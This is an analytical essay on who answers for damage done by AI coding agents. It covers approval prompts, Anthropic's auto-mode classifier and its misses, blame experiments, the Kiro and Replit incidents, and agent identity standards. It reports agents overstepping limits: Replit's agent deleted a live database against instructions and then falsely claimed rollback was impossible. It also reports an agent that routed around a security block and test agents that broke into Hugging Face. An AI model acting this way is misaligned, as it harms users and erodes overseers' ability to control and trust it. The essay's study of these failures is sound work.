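Even a developer who reads every permission prompt may not have agreed to the result. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people give agents tasks, permission systems check individual operations, and harm appears in the outcome. A log could record 47 approvals of operations that each look reasonable, without showing that together they do something the developer would never have accepted.

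The opposite mistake is to treat agreement to a task as agreement to every step. An employee at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the employee may have meant only those on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes another agent that was asked to "cancel my job" and picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

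An agent can make changes its user did not ask for without breaking any rule. In Salerno and colleagues' study, one developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The operating system and the harness both allowed this. On the view that the agent is an extension of the user, the developer made those changes, despite not having asked for them.

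Refusing a command can also be ambiguous. A developer may mean that the agent shouldn't use that command, or that it shouldn't pursue the aim behind it at all. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on without asking, and he could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set.

A plan is more detailed than the task but less detailed than the steps, and developers seem to find plans easier to judge, given the 39 percent rejection rate. Approving one plan also causes less fatigue than approving fifty commands. But a plan written in English leaves the agent to choose the commands, so the developer also needs to know when the agent departs from the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested wanted it to check in before leaving the plan, compared with 34 percent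 of the others.

Huang suggests that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has granted a licence rather than defined a task. This is a high standard for software, where people often discover what they want by seeing a first attempt. Still, a developer who makes an open-ended request is agreeing to let the agent make choices within some limits. The developer can answer for granting that freedom and for its limits more easily than for each choice.

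### Is the developer a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version the person protects the system, because blaming the nearest operator leaves the reputation of the technology, and of those who built and managed it, largely intact.

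One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information, and managers had put up with a recurring fault in the plant's filters.

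Approval prompts put developers in a partly similar position. The developer sees a command but not its effect, much as the operators saw the wrong tank. The approval also makes the developer look more in control than they were, because the log records a deliberate yes even though the developer may have been clicking through the fiftieth similar prompt.

If most people approve a dangerous command in these conditions, a developer's approval is weak evidence that they were unusually careless. Defenders of sole responsibility can rightly answer that common behaviour can still be negligent, just as a driver who speeds is still to blame when everybody speeds. But a driver can simply slow down, whereas a developer who stays alert through hundreds of prompts a day loses much of the benefit of having an agent. A vendor that has published evidence that prompts fail also has less excuse for relying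 on them as its main safeguard.

The comparison with Three Mile Island is also weaker because the operators didn't choose the plant's design, while a developer chooses the task, the mode and often the access. Developers chose to start a quarter of Claude Code sessions without prompts. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work accounted for 2.1 percent. Together, these two factors left most of the variation unexplained, but the figures fit the idea that personal choice matters.

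That choice carries less weight when the developer merely accepts a setting someone else chose. Jeroen Vonk, a developer who had switched to auto mode before Anthropic made it the default, writes of his own choice in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) that "if it went wrong that was on me". He regards a default differently, because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it." Employers can choose the mode too. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

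The idea of a crumple zone therefore fits an employee who clicked through an approval prompt in a setup that others chose, but it hardly fits a developer who knowingly turned off the prompts on a machine with live credentials.

### When software gives the approval

In auto mode, the developer no longer decides on most individual actions. Claude Code automatically allows file reads and edits inside the project. It sends most other actions, including shell commands that the developer's own narrower rules don't already allow, to a classifier, which compares them with a list of forbidden kinds of action, then with exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't influence the decision. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row,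 or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent, a rough estimate given so few cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user reading the prompt would at least know what they had meant.

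Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it doesn't replace careful review of high-stakes systems. Auto mode looks better in the August comparison with typical users because typical users aren't careful. A developer who would otherwise skip all prompts is safer in auto mode, but one who really does read each command gives up some safety.

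The classifier's instructions also conflict with the idea that an agent is an extension of its user. They treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Before a command runs, Claude Code therefore distinguishes what the developer wanted from what the agent decided by itself. But once the command runs, GitHub or the cloud provider generally attributes it to the developer.

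Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that Claude makes permission decisions "on your behalf", while Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that a second model reviews actions "instead of you". "Instead of you" is more accurate about who checks. In pair-programming terms, software now does the driver's work and part of the navigator's, and the developer may not be watching.

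After an accident, colleagues can't reasonably ask the developer why they approved a command they never saw. Anthropic wrote the classifier's default rules and decided how cautious to make it, so Anthropic should explain why the classifier let the command through.

The developer can often still limit some of what the agent can access, and those limits work even when both the developer and the classifier make a mistake. Willison draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's figures and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that has only the test database's password can't wipe the live database, however many prompts the developer approves.

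## Who is blamed when an agent does damage?

Limits on access reduce the damage an agent can do, but agents still delete things that people wanted to keep. Colleagues, managers and journalists then decide whose fault it was, sometimes before anyone has worked out what happened. In spring 2026 two research teams published experiments on how people assign blame when an AI system is involved. The experiments used stories about bank loans and hacking, so applying the results to a developer and a coding agent takes some care.

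### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank team that handled loan applications, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An internal audit found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

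In every experiment, the person got a larger share when the partner was an AI system. The gap was 7 points in the first experiment (47.8 against 40.8) and 9 to 14 points in the others, though the largest may be 13 because the paper gives two values for one average. The gap appeared whether participants imagined themselves in the team or judged somebody else. It was nearly as large for a filing error that made another team work some overtime as for falsified financial records.

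A person with an AI partner can still pass on some of the blame, but less of it than a person with a human partner. In the first experiment, participants gave themselves 47.8 points, which left slightly more than half for the AI. In the other three, the human got between 56 and 66 points. One might have expected people to blame an AI partner more than a human one, because people tend to pass blame on and many distrust algorithms.

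In the second experiment, participants also rated how freely each team member could act. They gave the person about 70 out of 100 when the partner was an AI system and about 53 when the partner was a colleague. This difference in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the gap in responsibility. Whether participants thought the AI had something like a mind did not explain the gap, and neither did feeling that AI threatened their worth at work. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people see an AI system as carrying out a role within fixed limits, and the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it.

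That explanation is plausible but less well supported than the main finding. The researchers varied the partner and only asked about autonomy afterwards, so some other factor could have made people see the human as both freer and more responsible. They did not publish their analysis plan beforehand, and the first experiment only just reached statistical significance, though the later ones gave much clearer results. All the experiments asked people about an invented bank, where no one's job or reputation was at stake.

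Software teams often face the same uncertainty as the participants. A colleague may know that a database is gone and that the developer uses an agent, without knowing which of them chose the command. If the loan results carry over, the colleague will tend to blame the developer, and more strongly than the developer would. In the fourth experiment, participants gave a person called Jo 64 points for a mistake shared with an AI system, but gave themselves 56 in the same position.

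### When the story makes clear who decided

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, removed the uncertainty. In their basic story, an ordinary user called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself that the best way is to break into bank accounts, and customers lose millions. Participants rated the user and the AI system separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They could therefore blame one more without blaming the other less.

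Carro and Lagnado then varied who set the goal and who chose the means. In later versions they added the company that made the AI, or split the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The table gives the average blame, rounded to whole points. Between 50 and 85 people judged each version.

| Version of the story | User | AI system | Company that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
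| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for nothing, AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| User orders the hack, company had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money and leaves, AI chooses to hack, company had skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hack, AI has two parts | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | Not mentioned |
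| User asks for money, AI with two parts chooses to hack | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not mentioned |

The user got most of the blame when he ordered the hack, and the AI system got most of it when it chose the hack itself. This is the expected result if people care about who picked the harmful means. But the first version also describes Brown as a "malicious user", and he commits a crime on purpose, so the 87 points measure bad intent as well as control. A developer who types the wrong folder name into an instruction has the same control but no bad intent, and would presumably get less blame.

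Making the AI still more independent changed almost nothing. In the third version, Brown only tells the system about his political plans and his wish to raise campaign money, and it seeks wealth and influence without being asked. Participants still gave him 49 points, about the same as when he had asked for money. People seem willing to blame a user a good deal merely for being in the conversation, which should worry anyone whose agent misunderstands an ordinary request.

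Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the vague instruction and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown got 94 points for that decision, compared with 74 when the AI made it. The AI got 26 points for giving the vague instruction, compared with 50 when the human gave it. People judged the human more harshly than the AI in both roles, by 20 to 24 points.

This fits the loan experiments better than the headline results suggest. When people know that the AI chose the harmful means, they blame it more than the user, though less than they would blame a human who did the same. When they don't know who chose, as in the loan stories, they seem to assume that the human was in control. Both teams explain their results by perceived autonomy. How much blame a developer gets therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone can show who chose the command. The agent's transcript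 might show this, but a logged approval can be misleading, as Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests.

Earlier research is also mixed. Carro and Lagnado list studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than the humans involved, one in which they judged the machine and the humans about equally in a healthcare setting, and another in which they blamed a farm robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. The kind of work evidently matters, and people in software have their own expectations about who checks what.

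### Adding the company, and changing the words

Participants blamed the user less when the story included the company that made the AI. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36, while the company got 82. This happened even though the user had gone grocery shopping while the system worked, and the company said it expected users to provide "continuous and attentive oversight". Participants gave this expectation little weight. Coding-agent vendors make a similar demand when they tell customers to check each command.

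They had good reason, because this company had skipped security tests that could have caught the problem. A vendor that had tested its product properly and explained the risks might have been blamed less. The two figures for the user also come from separate groups of people, recruited at different times, and the stories differ in more than whether the company appears. When the user ordered the hack, adding the company did not change how much blame the user got. The company still got 78 points for releasing a system it knew could attack banks.

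People can blame the company that made an agent less, or not at all, simply because the account of the accident leaves the company out. An incident review that begins with the developer's prompt and ends with the deleted table covers only the developer and the agent. If the review also covers the agent's default settings and test results, it brings in the company, and people may judge the developer more leniently even though they have learned nothing new about what the developer did.

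The versions with a two-part AI come closest to testing a change of description alone. In these, a model interprets the request and a tool carries out the hack, roughly as a model and a harness share the work in a coding agent. Brown made the same request, but his blame fell from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over more parties when the story names more of them. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two-part story omits Brown's explanation that he wanted the money for a campaign, and different people read it. Still, the result suggests that how a description divides up the machine can affect how people judge the human.

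Neither team kept the facts the same and varied only whether the AI was called a tool, a copilot or a teammate. In the loan experiments, all participants who read about an AI partner were told that a person had "teamed up with" it. Nyilasy and colleagues believe that people judge a teammate differently from a tool, but they compared an AI teammate with a human one and did not include a person using a tool. They suggest that future studies compare an AI presented as an adviser with one presented as sharing the decision.

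In the loan stories, the AI was a team member, and participants still held the human more responsible than a human with a human teammate. This is some evidence against the worry that calling an agent a teammate gives careless developers an excuse, because a teammate can share the blame. A direct test would give every participant the same log and instruction from a real incident, such as a wiped test database, and vary whether they read that the developer had used a tool, worked with a copilot, and so on. If participants blamed the developer more with a copilot than with a tool, that would support the claim that the framing moves responsibility onto the human.

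### Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service for tracking spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud division, stopped working for customers in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage on 19 February 2026. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

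The Financial Times also described the arrangement behind the outage. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that covered the story, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person to approve the changes.

Amazon replied publicly the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI had caused it. The company said that the event was extremely limited, that no customer had asked about it, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

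These accounts differ less about the facts than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. Both accounts agree that the engineer's access was too broad. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, then the access and the agent's choice were both causes, in the sense that Porter and colleagues use. With narrower access, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, and if it had picked a smaller repair, the broad access would have done no harm. Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake shows that the access was dangerous, but not that the agent played no part. Gizmodo objects more bluntly that a person could have done it, but an AI agent did.

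Each side's account also resembles one of the versions in Carro and Lagnado's experiments. The Financial Times described an agent that received a problem and chose a destructive solution, and participants mostly blamed the AI in stories like that. Amazon described a tool that used whatever access a person had, so in its account the agent made no choice of its own. People who read only Amazon's account would probably blame the engineer more, and Kiro less, than people who read only the newspaper's, even if both groups agreed on everything the accounts have in common.

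It is also unclear who the "user" in "user error" is. An engineer with broader permissions than expected may not have set them or known about them. Whoever set up the role also made a mistake, and arguably so did whoever decided that a second approval was unnecessary. Amazon's statement doesn't identify the engineer or mention any punishment, so it is only a mild form of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It still attributes the failure to human error and leaves the product out of the explanation.

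However, Amazon itself carried out the remedy, introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, among other safeguards. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems without review, whether or not they use AI. This view partly supports Amazon because it makes access the main problem, but it also makes that problem Amazon's responsibility, since individual engineers don't decide how the company reviews access.

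Other outsiders blamed developers or the safeguards. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients complain of "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure to deliver give the AI too much latitude. He expected anyone using these tools to keep to normal reviews and testing. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester thought the safeguards were weak, because AI "guardrails" work more like suggestions than hard boundaries. He expected more outages that people will blame on AI. TechTarget also cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. It found that 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. A company can therefore expect its own engineers to skip the check sometimes, and should plan for that.

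Amazon had reasons to prefer an explanation without AI in it. It sells coding agents to its cloud customers, and Gizmodo writes that it reportedly steered its own engineers to Kiro over rival products, which annoyed some who preferred Claude. Amazon made the agent, encouraged its engineers to use it and ran the system that failed. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, a company that made an AI and neglected to test it got more blame than either the user or the AI. There is no evidence that Amazon neglected to test Kiro, but an account centred on the agent would have led readers to ask whether it had. The company's explanation may still be true, as misconfigured access is a very common cause of outages.

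The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false". According to the newspaper, Amazon had acknowledged an incident but said it had not affected a "customer-facing AWS service". An Amazon spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

### Amazon's shopping site

A few weeks later, Amazon's retail business had its own outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), republished from the Financial Times, reports that the business called a large group of engineers to a meeting on 10 March. The newspaper had seen a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also named "novel GenAI usage", for which the company had not yet fully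 established safeguards. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference to AI's role from the note before the meeting.

Amazon answered that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one had involved AI tools. In that one, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, contradicting the Ars Technica headline. In the version Fortune quotes, the company said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let an engineering team's user error spread further than it should have.

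"User error" is a more reasonable description here than for the Kiro outage. The AI tool only gave advice, as GitHub's first Copilot did, and the engineer could have checked it before acting. In the version of Carro and Lagnado's story where the AI tells a human to hack a bank and the human does it, the human got 87 points of blame and the AI got 57. But if the engineer was following the AI's advice, it is hard to see how the cause could be unrelated to AI. The company had also let its own wiki go out of date. Amazon accepts some of the responsibility when it blames its systems for letting the error spread.

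If the reviewers found that AI had played a part in only one outage, they were right to delete the reference, because one outage isn't a trend. Someone might instead have removed it to protect the company's products, and the public evidence doesn't show which happened. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that blaming the human too readily can distort what an organisation learns from a failure. Amazon seems to have learned something specific, since it updated its internal guidance. But an engineer reading a review that mentions only "user error" would learn to be more careful without finding out that the AI tool had been reading old pages.

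### Replit's deleted database

Replit, which lets people build and run software in a web browser, faced a similar failure in July 2025 and described it very differently. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people running software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then generated messages claiming that it had panicked and that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

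Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised to separate development databases from live ones and to add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without it changing their code. He also offered Lemkin a refund. Masad said the agent had deleted the data, but he treated the failure as his company's to fix and did not suggest that Lemkin should have supervised the agent better.

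Both companies responded by changing what an agent or engineer could access, so they seem to have agreed about the underlying problem. The difference in blame partly reflects who controlled what. Replit sold Lemkin a service that included the agent, the database and the connection between them, and he had expressly forbidden changes. The Amazon engineer, who worked for the company that owned the system, had allowed Kiro to make changes. A company also risks less by blaming an unnamed employee than by blaming a customer with a large audience, and Masad may have had that in mind.

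Masad's response shows that an agent's maker can take the blame for a deletion while the user still answers for their own part. Lemkin could explain what he had asked for, and the explanation counted strongly in his favour. The case doesn't show that vendors generally accept responsibility. Lemkin had documented the accident in public, day by day, so an apology was probably the best commercial choice. A less prominent customer might have been referred to the terms of service instead.

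### A developer's lost files

In September 2026 a developer lost about 48,000 files to Claude Code. Responsibility for a loss like this is harder to assign than in the Replit and Amazon cases. Replit ran the whole service its agent worked on, and Amazon owned both the agent and the system that failed. Anthropic makes Claude Code, but the program usually runs on a computer owned by the developer or their employer, under an account that can delete all the developer's files.

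People's judgment of such a loss would probably depend on what the developer had asked for. A developer who told the agent to empty a folder but named the wrong one chose the harmful step, like the user who ordered the hack, though without the malice. One who asked for a tidier project and lost files is closer to the user who only asked for money. Many people would also change their view of who should have prevented the loss if the developer had switched off approval prompts or told the agent to stay out of certain folders.

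Even if colleagues and the public mostly blamed the agent, a developer in this position would often bear the cost because of the vendors' terms and the limits of the European directive described earlier.

### When no individual user is involved

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI also traced the attack to its agents in a technical report, and later paused part of its model training for two weeks. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach.

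No developer had started these agents to do a task for them, so there was no outside user to blame. People at OpenAI had designed the test and decided how to isolate the agents, but the senator directed his questions to the company. Amazon had also made Kiro, the agent that caused its outage, and used it in its own business. But an engineer had let Kiro make the changes, so Amazon could attribute the error to a user.

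## What would it take to treat the agent as a separate actor?

Amazon could attribute the Kiro outage to a user partly because, according to The Decoder, the agent had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it. With a separate identity, Kiro would have needed someone to choose its permissions, and its name could have appeared in the logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* calls an agent inheriting its user's access the "default failure mode", because nothing then separates what the person did from what the agent decided.

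### Impersonation and delegation

Web services have had a standard way to distinguish a user from software acting for them since before Copilot existed. OAuth lets a person give an app access to an account without giving it the password. The app receives an access token, which it presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains how a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693.

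The specification covers both impersonation, in which the token identifies only the user to the service, and delegation, in which it identifies the agent too. Access can be limited even under impersonation, since Jones and colleagues allow for tokens that cover a few actions, expire quickly or work only once. An agent with such a token could do little damage, but the log would still attribute everything it did to the user.

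Suppose a developer called Maria asks an agent to push a fix to the code of her company's billing system. The agent's software sends a request to the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The request must include a subject token, which represents Maria. If it includes no other token, the server can only issue one for impersonation. For delegation, the software adds an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks both, applies the company's rules and may then issue a token with contents like these:

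```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "exp": 1790000000,
  "scope": "push:billing",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" }
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, is the person whose authority the token carries, and "act" identifies the actor using it. The other lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the time it expires and what it permits. An impersonation token would look the same but have no "act" line.

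| Design | What the code server could log |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | 14:02 maria@example.com pushed to billing |
| Delegation | 14:02 coding-agent-17, for maria@example.com, pushed to billing |

The specification doesn't set a format for logs, so this depends on the code server. A server that recorded only the subject would write the first line in both cases.

Maria's own token can also contain a "may_act" entry naming the agent that may act for her, which lets the authorization server refuse any other. If her agent hands the push to a second agent, the new token can list the first agent inside the entry for the second. The code server must then base its decision on Maria's details and the second agent's, and treat the first agent's listing only as a record of who acted earlier.

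### A Git name or a bot account

The easiest step is to give the agent its own author name in Git. This takes a minute and lets colleagues search for the agent's work, but the agent keeps the developer's permissions because it still pushes with the developer's key. The name is also weak evidence of who wrote a commit. The blogger safnet (2025) copied Copilot's author details from an earlier commit into a new one, which then looked like Copilot's work except that it lacked GitHub's green "Verified" badge.

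A bot account takes more effort. The developer registers a second account on the code server, gives it its own key and adds it to the two or three repositories the agent needs. The server then refuses the bot access to any other private repository, and its log shows the bot's name.

Giving the agent its own key works only if it can't reach the developer's. If both keys are in the same home folder, an agent that fails with one may try the other, much as Codex switched to a different Windows tool after Sophos' software blocked it. The agent therefore needs a separate operating-system account, a container or a virtual machine, with its own copy of the project's tools. Setting this up takes most of the effort, and the separation also protects the rest of the developer's files.

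### How GitHub identifies its hosted agent

A maker can also run the agent on its own servers and give it an identity there, as GitHub does with Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent). According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot is the author of the agent's commits, and the developer who set the task is listed as co-author. In the VS Code episode described earlier, the developer was the author and Copilot the co-author. The agent signs its commits, so they carry the "Verified" badge that safnet's fake lacked, and each commit message links to a log of the session. A reviewer can see who started the task and what the agent did without access to the developer's laptop.

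The agent's rights are also narrow. It can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. Only people with write access to the project can give it work. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares it to an outside contributor to an open-source project. By default, a person has to approve the project's automated workflows before they run on the agent's code, because they may have access to secrets. Administrators can turn this requirement off.

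GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't provide one that counts, so another reviewer has to approve it. Otherwise a developer could approve Copilot's change as if it were a colleague's, which would defeat a rule that two people must see every change. Automations can also start the agent, on a schedule or after some event. GitHub attributes their pull requests to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve them either. In a project that requires no approvals, however, the requester may be the only person who looks at the code.

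GitHub treats the agent as a separate actor in the commit record but treats the developer as the author when it counts approvals. These are compatible because the record is about who did the work, while the approval rule is about who has an interest in the work being approved.

GitHub has since given the developer more prominence. Release notes used to credit Copilot alone for its pull requests, but in June GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) announced that they would name the developer "with" Copilot. The same day, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) announced that a search for a person's pull requests would also return those Copilot had opened for them. A developer who accepts credit for an agent's work will find it harder to disown it when it fails. But anyone who wants to know how much a person wrote without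 the agent now has to separate that person's work from the agent's.

A newer feature could weaken the approval rule. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can count Copilot's automatic reviews towards the required approvals. The feature is in preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub does not say in the announcement whether Copilot may approve pull requests that it wrote. Copilot can already review them automatically, although GitHub (2026) first had to decide whom to bill, because a bot's pull request is not tied to a licensed account. If those approvals counted, one vendor's software could write and approve a change, and the only person involved might be the requester, whose own approval GitHub does not count.

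### Allowing only what both may do

The most demanding option is for each service to check the user and the agent separately, and to allow an action only if both have permission. Suppose Maria can push to 40 repositories and delete branches in them. Her company lets the agent push to three repositories, one of which Maria can't open, and doesn't let it delete anything. When the agent works for Maria, it can push to the two repositories they have in common.

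The agent's limits protect the company if the agent misreads a request or follows planted instructions. Maria's limits stop her from using an agent with broad access to reach a repository that is closed to her. Security researchers call a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority a "confused deputy". RFC 8693 doesn't require services to apply both sets of limits, but a delegation token gives them the names they need to do so.

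Every service would have to support such tokens, but many databases accept only a password. A company can put a gateway in front of these databases to hold the password and check each request. Infosecurity Magazine recommends enforcing limits at a point the agent doesn't control, because an agent can't reliably police itself. Files on the developer's laptop would still need a sandbox or a separate account.

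### What standards bodies have proposed

Standards bodies have published principles and drafts for agents, but no finished standard. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, recommends delegation over impersonation. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published it as a white paper, so services don't have to follow it.

Two proposals to the IETF would fill gaps in RFC 8693. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across several kinds of token, including what type of entity each one is. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers work that passes through several agents. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors, but it has no common rules for passing the list on or checking it. The second proposal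 defines six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the list the receiving service sees.

Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after about six months unless renewed. McGuinness's draft was due to lapse on 1 November 2026 and that of Prasad and colleagues on 17 December. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that agents came up in two working groups and in an exploratory session on delegation and traceability at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in late 2026. Flanagan points out that standards groups have worked on the underlying problems for decades.

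In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a concept paper and received around 650 emails. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a voluntary practice guide for companies.

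According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said most respondents wanted to adapt existing standards rather than invent new ones. He also warned against "consent exhaustion", the problem Anthropic measured when testers approved dangerous commands. A delegation system that asked Maria to authorise every token would cause the same problem.

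Governments face the same gap. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well national identity systems could support agents. The systems are strong at identifying the person who approves an action, but the means to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority are still "to be built". The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has started a group on agent identity, which was due to hold its first in-person meeting on 30 November 2026.

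### Costs and objections

Separate identities for agents have to be maintained. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske, who chairs a Kantara Initiative group on identity risk, warns that accounts can remain after their agents are gone and that attackers can use forgotten credentials. An agent can also gain new abilities while its permissions stay the same, which Fiske's group calls "identity drift". This happens to a coding agent whenever its maker updates the model.

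Credentials that expire automatically remove some of the work of giving an agent its own account, and the maker of a hosted agent does most of the rest. A second account may still not be worth the trouble for a freelancer working alone on a laptop, since nobody else reads the logs. A key that gives access to only one project would help more. The case for separate accounts is much stronger in a company, where a colleague may have to reconstruct an accident months later.

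Others object that giving the agent its own name doesn't take away any of its rights. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer for agents will show who is making a request but not whether to allow it. This is true, and the Git name is the clearest example. But a system that can't distinguish the agent from Maria can't give it fewer rights than she has, so the agent needs its own name before its rights can be limited.

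Administrators can also use the name to give an agent more freedom than people have. In 2025 GitHub's agent couldn't sign its commits, so it couldn't contribute to projects that required signatures. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) describes a setting that let administrators exempt the agent from chosen rules that still applied to everyone else. The agent began signing commits in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), so it no longer needs an exemption from that rule.

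A more serious worry is that naming the agent gives people something to blame other than the human. The bank experiments described earlier suggest that people won't readily excuse the human, and the law may not either. A California law, AB 316, rules out the defence that "the AI did it", as Srinivasan (2026) explains. But when systems from three companies interact, the law doesn't specify which company is barred from using that defence. The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes also requires a court to identify who authorised the act. A log entry that names both Maria and her agent helps the court do this, while one that names only the agent could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

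### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison wrote that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account seemed to run on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal. The project requires a human who understands each new contribution, and it had reserved this task for beginners to learn on.

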